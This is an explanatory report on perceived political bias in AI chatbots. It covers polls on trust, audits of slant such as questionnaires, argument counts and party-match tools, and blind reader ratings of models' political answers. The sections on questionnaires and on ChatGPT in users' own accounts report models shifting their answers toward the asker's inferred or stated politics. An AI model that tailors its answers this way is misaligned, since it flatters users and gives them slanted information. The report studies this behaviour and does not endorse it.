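# Perceived Political Bias in AI Chatbots and Its Effect on Trust, Use and Support for Regulation

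## What perceived political bias is, and how it could affect trust

Perceived political bias in AI chatbots is the impression that programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok favour one political side when they answer questions. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, people in both parties have this impression, but it is more common among Republicans than Democrats. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, warned that politicization, whether deliberate or only perceived, could undermine both public trust in AI systems and their adoption. The evidence for this causal claim is harder to interpret than it first appears.

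Political bias can enter a chatbot's answers at any of several stages. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Developers then adjust the model, often by training it toward answers that people rate highly. The finished product adds the company's standing instructions, search tools and, in many cases, a memory of earlier conversations.

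About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 5,119 adults by the nonpartisan pollster Pew Research Center. Fewer use them for political information. In an October 2025 survey analysed in *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026), about two in ten Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week.

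In US party terms, "left" means the liberal or progressive positions more common among Democrats, and "right" means the conservative positions more common among Republicans. Pollsters usually count independents who lean toward a party as part of that party.

### Slant, perceived slant and belief in bias

Slant is a systematic tilt of answers toward one party or ideology, and it shows in the choice of arguments, their order or their wording. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues asked several language models whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty, then had Americans rate the answers. Hall's article *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, compares three of them. Raters placed the answer from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, well to the left and the answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right. They scored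 the answer from Google's Gemini as neutral.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) quotes the answer rated as left-leaning, which recommended abolishing the death penalty because it gives nobody a second chance. The answer also said, "Removing the death penalty promotes fairness," but did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. Gemini's answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

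Qwen's answer took a position openly, but an answer can also favor one side without saying anything false or making a recommendation. Suppose a chatbot replies that an execution cannot be reversed, that US courts have exonerated people on death row and that many countries have given up the practice. All of this is true, but a reader who wants to keep the death penalty will notice that every fact supports abolition. Another chatbot could reply, just as truthfully, that an executed murderer cannot kill again and that some victims' families want the sentence carried out. Hall thinks questions like this one have no correct answer against which to measure bias, so a researcher can only compare answers with one another.

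Measured slant is the slant score a chatbot gets under a tester's fixed procedure. The Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes written for people and scored the replies as they would a person's. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit, had two language models rate whole answers on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). On the death penalty, a tester might count the arguments for each position. Such scores are repeatable, but another procedure may give the same chatbot a different score.

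Perceived slant is the slant that readers report in a particular answer, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Hall's raters did not know which chatbot had written each answer, but the Republicans still saw more left-wing slant than the Democrats did.

Belief in bias is a person's general opinion that a chatbot favours one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured it in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* by asking people to place ChatGPT on a five-point scale from "a strong left-wing bias" to "a strong right-wing bias", with "relatively neutral" in the middle. People can answer this without having read any of ChatGPT's political answers. Someone could believe Gemini is biased because of a politician's speech, but call its answer on the death penalty fair when they don't know Gemini wrote it. Someone else could dislike Qwen's answer without drawing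 any conclusion about Qwen in general.

None of these three things measures error. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it gave the even-handed but absurd answer that this was for each individual to decide. Conversely, Hall told Harrison, readers may not perceive a factually correct answer as neutral.

### Trust in the answers, the company and the regulator

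Trust here means willingness to rely on a chatbot's information. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines it slightly more strictly, as willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's outputs without checking them independently. The paper distinguishes this attitude from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and from reliance, which is behaviour. The distinction matters because people often rely on tools they say they distrust. The paper cites a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

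Researchers have not agreed on one definition of trust, and the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* notes that this makes findings hard to compare. Polls also word their questions about trust differently. Shin found that 12% of people trust political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always". In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 7% of people said they trust what chatbots tell them about the government "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 71% said "only a little" or "not at all". The gap between 12% and 7% may reflect the wording as much as any change in opinion.

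Trust in a chatbot's answers also differs from trust in the company that makes it and trust in the government that oversees that company. A Republican in Ohio might ask ChatGPT how a ballot measure would change local taxes and act on the explanation, even though she suspects that the company's executives favour Democrats and doubts that they will develop AI responsibly. She might also have moderate confidence in the Trump administration to regulate them. A single poll question about whether she "trusts AI" would not separate her high trust in the answers from her low trust in the company and her moderate trust in the regulator.

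Pew Research Center (2026) found that 5% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 8% had that much confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Each party's views shifted more on government than on companies. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government as regulator fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. If the Ohio voter's party lost the White House, her confidence in the regulator might drop without any change in what she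 thinks of ChatGPT's answers.

Adoption means actual use of chatbots. A stated intention to use them is weaker evidence, since people do not always do what they say they will. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how likely people were to use ChatGPT in future to challenge their own opinions, which measures intention. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether and how often people use chatbots now, which is closer to measuring adoption but still depends on honest and accurate answers.

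### From an answer to a policy view

People who worry about perceived bias assume a sequence of effects. A reader notices that a chatbot's answer is slanted and comes to believe the chatbot is biased in general. That belief lowers trust, lower trust reduces use, and the reader ends up wanting different rules for AI. Each step has at least one other possible explanation that would produce the same pattern in a survey.

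| Link | What the claim requires | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to perception | Readers detect a tilt in the text | Party loyalty makes a fair answer look hostile |
| Perception to belief | Readers generalise from answers they have read | The belief comes from politicians or news coverage, and then colours the reading |
| Belief to trust | Thinking a chatbot biased makes people rely on it less | Party loyalty, or distrust of institutions generally, causes both |
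| Trust to use | People who trust a chatbot less use it less | Age, interest and usefulness decide who uses it |
| Use to policy view | Experience with chatbots, or avoidance of them, shapes views on regulation | People judge regulation by who is in government |

The first rival explanation is the hostile media effect, long studied in media research, which is the tendency of opposing partisans to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. It cannot be the whole explanation here, because Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives ratings by party. People may also have read different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions with the memory feature on and off, and the answers shifted slightly toward each user's own party when memory was on. Two people who disagree about ChatGPT's politics may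 therefore each be accurately describing the answers they received.

On the third link, between belief in bias and trust, Shin's survey suggests that belief in bias was not the main reason trust was low. If it strongly reduced trust, Republicans should trust chatbots less than Democrats do. In October 2025, only about one in ten people in either party trusted chatbots for political information, with almost no gap between the parties, whereas more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. The link could still exist, because Democrats may have had other reasons for distrust, and there is little room for a gap when so few people trust a source.

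Chatbot use varies with factors other than trust, including age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Because older and younger Americans also differ in their politics, a simple comparison of users with non-users could mistake an effect of age for an effect of political suspicion. Support for regulation may not depend on use, since someone who has never used a chatbot can still believe that chatbots are biased and want the government to act.

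### What polls and experiments can show

A poll could find that people who think chatbots are biased also trust them less, even if neither view affects the other. Suppose a poll surveys 100 Republicans, 60 of whom think chatbots are biased, and 100 Democrats, 20 of whom do. Suppose also that 60% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats distrust chatbots, whatever they believe about bias. Of the 80 people who think chatbots are biased, 40 (36 Republicans and 4 Democrats) distrust them, which is 50%. Of the other 120 people, 40 (24 Republicans and 16 Democrats) distrust them, which is 33%. The 17-point gap would be due entirely to party.

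An analyst who knew everyone's party could compare people within each party, and in this example the gap would disappear. But real surveys never record everything that might matter, such as a natural distrust of large companies. Causation may also run the other way, if people who already dislike chatbots are more willing to believe accusations against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison raise this kind of objection to an earlier study of chatbot persuasion, which measured people's beliefs about neutrality without trying to change them.

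In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to one of four groups before a short conversation with ChatGPT. One group saw only a waiting screen, and another read a general caution that AI systems may be imperfect. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they did not support (their out-party), so Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. The fourth read a stronger version that included details of the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Because assignment was random, the groups began with much the same mix of parties, ages and prior attitudes, including attitudes the study did not measure. If the warned groups then trust chatbots less, by more than chance would explain, the warning is the cause.

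The researchers randomly assigned a message, so the experiment can show how the message affected trust, but not whether perceived bias caused that effect. A paragraph about Altman's donations could lower trust by making the company look bad as well as by making ChatGPT's answers seem slanted. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who lost some trust used ChatGPT less afterwards, which would require a record of their later behaviour.

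### How large an effect is

Studies measure trust on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size called *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores around their average. If average trust is 5.0 out of 10 among people who read a warning and 5.2 among people who read nothing, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* = (5.0 − 5.2) ÷ 2 = −0.1. The minus sign means the warned group trusts less.

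DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest warning had an effect of exactly that size on general trust in AI chatbots (*d* = −0.10). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was −0.17 to −0.04. The same warning had a larger effect, −0.31, on how persuasive people said ChatGPT had been.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the usual labels for *d* (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) arbitrary, and notes that a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it meant fewer suicides. Lakens also describes a more intuitive way to express an effect, as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. With no effect, the chance is 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.10 means that a random person who read the warning has about a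 47% chance of reporting more trust than a random person who did not, and a *d* of −0.31 means the chance is about 41%.

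## What chatbots say on political questions, and how testers score it

Testers can check a chatbot for political slant by giving it a political questionnaire, classifying the arguments in its open-ended answers, or comparing its opinions with the positions of real parties. All three methods have mostly found a left-wing slant, in Europe as well as the United States. But the size of the slant depends heavily on the test procedure, and for a few chatbots the direction does too.

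### Political questionnaires

Researchers often test chatbots with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. Researchers enter each statement into the chatbot and record which option it selects.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave the quiz to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored strong agreement with a right-wing statement as +2 and strong disagreement as −2, and reversed the signs for left-wing statements. All six models averaged below zero, from −1.23 to −0.42. The models also leaned left on Pew's Political Typology quiz, and their answers to 1,540 Pew survey questions resembled Democrats' answers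 more often than Republicans'.

Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as having no political direction. Someone who mildly agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62 = +0.26, slightly right of centre. The models still scored well to the left, so this imbalance cannot explain their scores.

The asker's stated identity matters much more. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions with an opening line in which the asker claimed to be either a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. Without that line, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a Democrat.

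Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which option the questioner wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. The researchers accept that the models are probably also responding partly to the phrase "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Under either explanation, a questionnaire score measures the answers a model gives an anonymous tester, and a Republican who has mentioned his politics to a chatbot may get quite different ones.

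Brookings asked its seven chatbots every quiz question three times, in a new chat window each time, and scored the most frequent answer. Most of the mainstream chatbots leaned left, but Gemini consistently refused to answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier research, yet it scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, was the most conservative of the seven on the Political Compass Test and was at the far right of Pew's scale. On 42.5% of the questions, Arya's three answers were not all the same. Brookings acknowledges that scoring only the most frequent answer hides this inconsistency.

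Other models have been steadier. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, describes a study in which 16 models took one political test dozens of times. Fifteen consistently scored on the left, and changing the order or wording of the questions made little difference. Asking a model to describe its own politics can't replace this kind of testing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models called themselves centrist while their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

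However, few people ask a chatbot whether it agrees or strongly agrees with a slogan. OpenAI, which described its own bias test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has made a similar criticism of questionnaires. A model that picks left-wing options from a list might still explain both sides fairly to someone who asks an open question.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test that let chatbots answer in their own words. The newspaper put 30 political questions to six models and labelled each answer according to whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these shares of left-only answers:

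| Model | Maker | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and only one of its answers gave exclusively right-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-only answers. On trans rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position, which matches the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk.

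Each model was asked 30 questions, so one answer changes its score by 3.3 percentage points. Claude, Grok and Arya gave 13, 12 and 15 left-only answers, so their order in the table means very little. GPT-5.5 gave 24 and Gemini gave 2, a gap far too wide to be due to chance.

Arya's result is odd, given how far to the right it scored on the Brookings quizzes. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or it may have trained Arya to choose conservative options without changing the arguments it produces when it writes freely. The Brookings and Post data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

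### How much the instructions mattered

The Post gave each model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question, telling it to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. That leaves room for one argument and perhaps a short qualification, and most people who use chatbots set no such limit.

A later re-test put the Post's questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the original instructions, it got results close to the Post's. For example, 38% of Claude's answers were left-only, compared with 43% in the Post's test. The re-test then removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions on which one side's supposed position had little support.

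| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, disputed questions only | 16% | 0% |

The word limit accounts for only part of the change. For GPT-5.5, removing the remaining instructions cut the left-only share by another 28 points, although none of them mentioned politics. One told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The re-test raises the possibility that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, but this is only a guess, because the differences between versions of that sentence were within the margin of error.

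The last row of the table reflects a different objection, about the questions themselves. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would not give it. According to the re-test, questions on banning labour unions and on whether America needs authoritarianism have the same problem. A chatbot that rejects authoritarianism gets a left-only label, even though most conservatives reject it too. Another question was whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "should academic freedom prevail", a wording that makes one side sound unreasonable. The re-test kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

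GPT-5.5 gave both sides on the disputed questions 81% of the time, but a stricter scoring found at least some preference for the left in 73% of those same answers. It found a leftward preference in 30% of Claude's answers. The Post's procedure would label an answer "both" even if it spent one sentence on the case for the death penalty and four on the case against it. The Post's labels can therefore overstate slant when answers have to be very short, and understate it when a chatbot lists both sides but clearly prefers one.

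Both tests used the bare model, not the finished product, so neither the 80% nor the 34% is an exact measure of what ChatGPT's users see. The Post's figure is best read narrowly, as a measure of whose argument a model gives when it has room for only one.

### Newer models and the 2026 midterms

OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, have released newer models since the Post's test. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, differently, asking each whom to vote for in the US midterm elections and telling it to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

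Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the underlying counts for 479 races, with three answers per race from each model. GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers (75%) and refused in 313. Grok named a Republican in 952 (66%) and refused in 375. Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users would probably not have received these recommendations.

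Grok's preference for Republicans may come partly from what it found online. Its searches often turned up conservative sources, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so it is hard to say which caused the refusals. Convovo's results do not contradict the Post's finding that Grok 4.3 gave more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones, because the two tests used different versions of Grok and asked for different things.

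### Comparing answers with party positions

In countries with many parties, testers can use voting-advice tools, which compare a person's opinions with the parties' official positions. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which has 38 statements. They coded "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2, and calculated the match between a model and a party as follows:

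*match* = average over all statements of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| ÷ 2)

Identical answers score 1 point, answers one step apart score half a point and opposite answers score 0. A model that agreed with a party on 20 statements, differed by one step on 10 and took the opposite view on 8 would have a match of (20 + 5) ÷ 38, or 66%. A model that always answered "neutral" would have a 50% match with every party that took a side on every statement. It would look centrist without having expressed an opinion. This matters in practice because one of the models answered "neutral" to 21 statements in German and to none in English.

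All the models matched left-leaning parties better than right-leaning ones, and larger models leaned further left. The models were open ones, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, and newer models have since overtaken them. Exler and colleagues also placed each model on a scale based on where the parties sit in the German parliament. The largest models they tested averaged 22% to the left of the midpoint. The newly elected parliament was 37% to the right of it, so a model at the midpoint would still be well to the left of the German electorate.

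In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models from several families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on statements from Danish candidate quizzes. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that all the models scored at or left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats. The researchers also created fictional voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties, as a first choice. A left-of-centre score would not have predicted this pattern, so a chatbot's quiz answers are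 a poor guide to the advice it gives.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so many testers use another language model to score them. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, the scoring model receives a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer and places the chatbot's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5. Whether an answer counts as balanced therefore depends on how extreme the samples are.

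These judges usually agree fairly well with people. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the scores from a panel of three models correlated at 0.85 with the consensus of three human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. But the panel and the humans put about one answer in five on different sides of neutral. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.63, on 100 answers from the part of the study where the AI judges disagreed most with one another.

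Human experts also disagree about the political lean of answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), agreement between experts who labelled answers was only 0.65 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge cannot be expected to match a human standard this uncertain. Agreement also varies by topic. The two judges in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave the same label to 94% of answers, but their scores for how far an answer leaned had a correlation of only 0.40 on gun control. On climate change, they often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus counts as taking a position.

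The zero point is the hardest thing for a judge to get right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three AI judges a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one, on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5. The judges easily told the three apart, but they put the balanced answer somewhat to the left. Either the judges or the answer that the researchers considered balanced may have been off-centre, so a chatbot with an average score of 15 from these judges might not be slanted at all. The problem is much smaller when a tester compares two sets of answers, because an error that pushes every score the same way cancels out.

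### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project compared ChatGPT's answers with and without memory in an audit of 160 users during the last four days before the 2026 midterms. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races and installed a browser extension that put the questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so each person asked every question twice in each memory setting to let the researchers separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. The researchers had two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judge the answers without information about which ones had used memory.

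With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. By the project's figures, a standard deviation was roughly 0.8 points on the judges' scale from −3 to +3, so the shift was about 0.08 points. The average would change by about that much if one answer in twelve moved by a single point and the rest did not move. No reader could notice an average change of that size in a single conversation.

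Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Most of the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

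The project calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change as it refines its methods. The average shift toward the user's party was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but it is so small that a modest revision could matter. The participants were also people willing to install the extension, who may use ChatGPT differently from others. The shift is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel produced, but they told their models the asker's politics explicitly and made them pick an option from a list.

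### Whether users' perceptions are right

These tests give good support to Americans who say that ChatGPT's answers lean left. OpenAI's models leaned left in the questionnaires, in the Post's test and, to a lesser degree, in the re-test. Hall's raters in both parties also saw nearly all models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB.

The evidence on other chatbots is less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the most left-wing scores on the Political Compass Test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most balanced model in the Post's test. Grok leaned left in the Post's results but right in Convovo's. Companies also change their models every few months, so an opinion that was accurate last year may be out of date.

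No test can show whether ChatGPT is better described as having "a strong left-wing bias" or a mild one, because the answer depends on where the centre is. A quiz, a parliament's seating plan and public opinion each have a different centre.

Users can also be right that an accurate answer has a political slant. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm, and Republicans used to cite it before Donald Trump changed the party's position. A chatbot that reports this evidence today will sound like a Democrat. A Republican who notices this is right that the answer helps Democrats, but would be wrong to infer from this that OpenAI intended it to.

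Almost all of these tests also scored answers that no ordinary user had asked for. To check whether a person judges ChatGPT fairly, researchers would need the answers that person received and the person's opinion of each one. The Princeton researchers collected answers from people's own accounts, but their preliminary results do not cover how slanted the participants thought those answers were.

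## How people rate political answers when they do not know which chatbot wrote them

In a study published in May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge chatbots' political answers without telling them which model had written each one. They collected 180,126 ratings, covering 24 models from eight companies and 30 political topics. Republicans and Democrats both saw most companies' models as left-leaning, though Republicans saw more slant.

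Tests that score questionnaires or count arguments depend on the tester's idea of what is left-wing, right-wing or balanced. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let readers decide because, as Hall argues in Free Systems, users' perceptions determine whether Americans will trust AI on politics. The readers' ratings therefore measure perceived slant. Since readers saw no brand names, their opinions of OpenAI or Elon Musk were unlikely to influence the results.

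### The questions and the instructions

The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, gun control, tariffs, defunding the police and whether Russia is an ally of the United States. Many questions named two options. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* quotes part of one, on whether the minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level. The researchers wanted questions that ordinary users might ask, so they also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of their suggestions.

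Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Washington Post's account of its own test, says the researchers gave the models the same standing instructions as the Post later did, but asked for longer answers. So the answers were not quite what a person would get by typing the same question into ChatGPT.

These instructions may have made the answers more one-sided. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the re-test of the Post's questions, removing the instructions made GPT-5.5's answers much less one-sided, even when the word limit had already been removed. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, and the re-test used AI judges instead of readers, so its figures can't be used to correct the 2025 ratings. But the result is a reason to doubt the researchers' statement to Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that models look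 left-slanted to users "by default".

### From a pair of answers to a score

Each respondent read a political question and two models' answers, side by side. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, from the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, describes the answers as anonymized. The respondent then said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were. Anyone who saw bias also gave its direction. The totals work out to exactly 18 judgements per person.

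Hall describes a model's score as the average of these evaluations. A simple version would give an answer −1 whenever a reader calls it slanted to the left, +1 whenever a reader calls it slanted to the right and 0 whenever a reader sees no slant:

*score* = (judgements of right-wing slant − judgements of left-wing slant) ÷ all judgements

The models and numbers in this table are invented. Each model gets 100 judgements.

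| Invented model | Slanted left | Slanted right | No slant | Score | Share slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 82 | −0.18 | 18% |
| B | 30 | 12 | 58 | −0.18 | 42% |
| C | 59 | 41 | 0 | −0.18 | 100% |

All three models have the same score, but most readers thought A was fair and nobody thought C was. An average near zero can mean that readers found a model balanced, or that they found it slanted but disagreed about the direction. Grimmer told Fox Business that the team could use the two survey questions to calculate the share of a model's answers that readers found biased and the direction of the bias.

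This kind of score measures how often readers see a slant, not how strong they think it is. An answer that every reader found very slightly left-leaning would score −1, while one that half found extremely left-leaning and half found fair would score −0.5.

It is easier to say which of two answers is more slanted than to rate one alone. But a mildly left-leaning answer may look fair next to a strongly left-leaning one. If the researchers pair models at random, each model is compared with a similar mix of others, so the ranking is still fair. A model's score could still shift if the researchers changed the set of models, even if its answers stayed the same.

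Schaul calls the sample nationally representative, while Entrepreneur describes the participants as Democrats and Republicans who used AI. If only AI users took part, the results may not hold for the roughly half of American adults who don't use chatbots.

### Which companies' answers looked slanted

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republican and Democratic readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. A question could fall outside this group because readers found the answers balanced or because the models took different sides, so the answers to the other 12 were not necessarily neutral.

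Readers saw the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Readers in both parties saw the second strongest in models from Musk's company xAI. The average ratings for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were close enough to neutral that chance could explain the difference.

The "four times" figure is much less reliable than the ranking of the two companies, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. For example, if OpenAI's score were −0.16 and Google's −0.04, a change of just 0.02 in Google's score would make the ratio either 8 or less than 3.

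Results for individual models show the same contrast. According to Fox Business, OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, and readers saw its answers as left-leaning on 27 topics and unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers saw its answers as left-leaning on six topics, right-leaning on three and unslanted on 21. If the published scores work like the simple version above, about 17 more readers in every 100 saw o3's answers as left-leaning than as right-leaning. That is a clear tendency, but many readers may still have seen no slant.

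Harrison reports that Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. This seems inconsistent with the neutral results for Google and DeepSeek. At least one of those two companies must be among the seven, so readers in both parties saw a slant in its models, yet its overall average did not differ reliably from zero. The most likely explanation is that the party counts include any average to the left of zero, however small. Grimmer similarly told Fox Business he was most surprised that all of the models had at least a slight leftward estimate. The count of seven is therefore good evidence of the direction of Democrats' perceptions but not of their strength.

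OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not meant to push particular viewpoints, that users can customise it and that their experiences may differ. Under its published rules for model behaviour, ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view" on political questions. The researchers replied that they had studied how the answers look to users, not what the companies intended. Both can be true, since a company can aim for neutrality and still produce answers that most readers think lean left.

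Hall has advised companies with an interest in how people judge AI. When he published the later results, he disclosed that he was a paid adviser to Meta, which makes its own language models, and to a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said both roles were unrelated to the research. His biography at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, now lists his eight years advising Meta as past work and his roles with a16z crypto's research team and Forum AI as current. According to the biography, Anthropic trained and evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 using a different test he built, which measures whether models resist authoritarian requests. Blind ratings give a researcher little opportunity to favour a company, but the choice of questions and instructions could still affect the ranking. Other researchers can check the scores by downloading the data from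 the Polarization Research Lab.

### Why the topic counts differ

Press reports say that readers saw o3 as left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics, but the study's abstract says that "one widely used model" leaned left on 24. That unnamed model may not be o3. OpenAI had released o3 only a month before the press coverage, so "widely used" would better describe an older model. The researchers may also have revised their analysis between versions of the results.

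Even a small revision could change how several topics are classified. With 24 models and 30 topics, each model would have received a few hundred judgements per topic if the researchers spread them evenly. If 300 judgements were split in the same proportions as those of invented model B, chance could move the average by about 0.07 in either direction. A topic with an average of −0.08 would then count as left-leaning and one with −0.06 as neutral, though no reader could tell the two apart. A stricter statistical test might lower the count from 27 topics to 24 without any change in how people saw the answers.

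Both numbers are consistent with the finding that nearly all the models looked left-leaning on 18 questions. That count covers the models as a group, and a single model can lean left on more topics than the group does.

### The later ratings of Grok

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated the ratings with the major models released by late summer 2025. All except Gemini again scored as noticeably left-leaning, but this time Grok, from xAI, was the furthest left.

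xAI had already come second in the first round, so this was a small change in rank. Grok's answers may have moved left, or OpenAI's newer models may have moved toward the centre. The set of models had changed too, and in a paired comparison that alone can alter a score.

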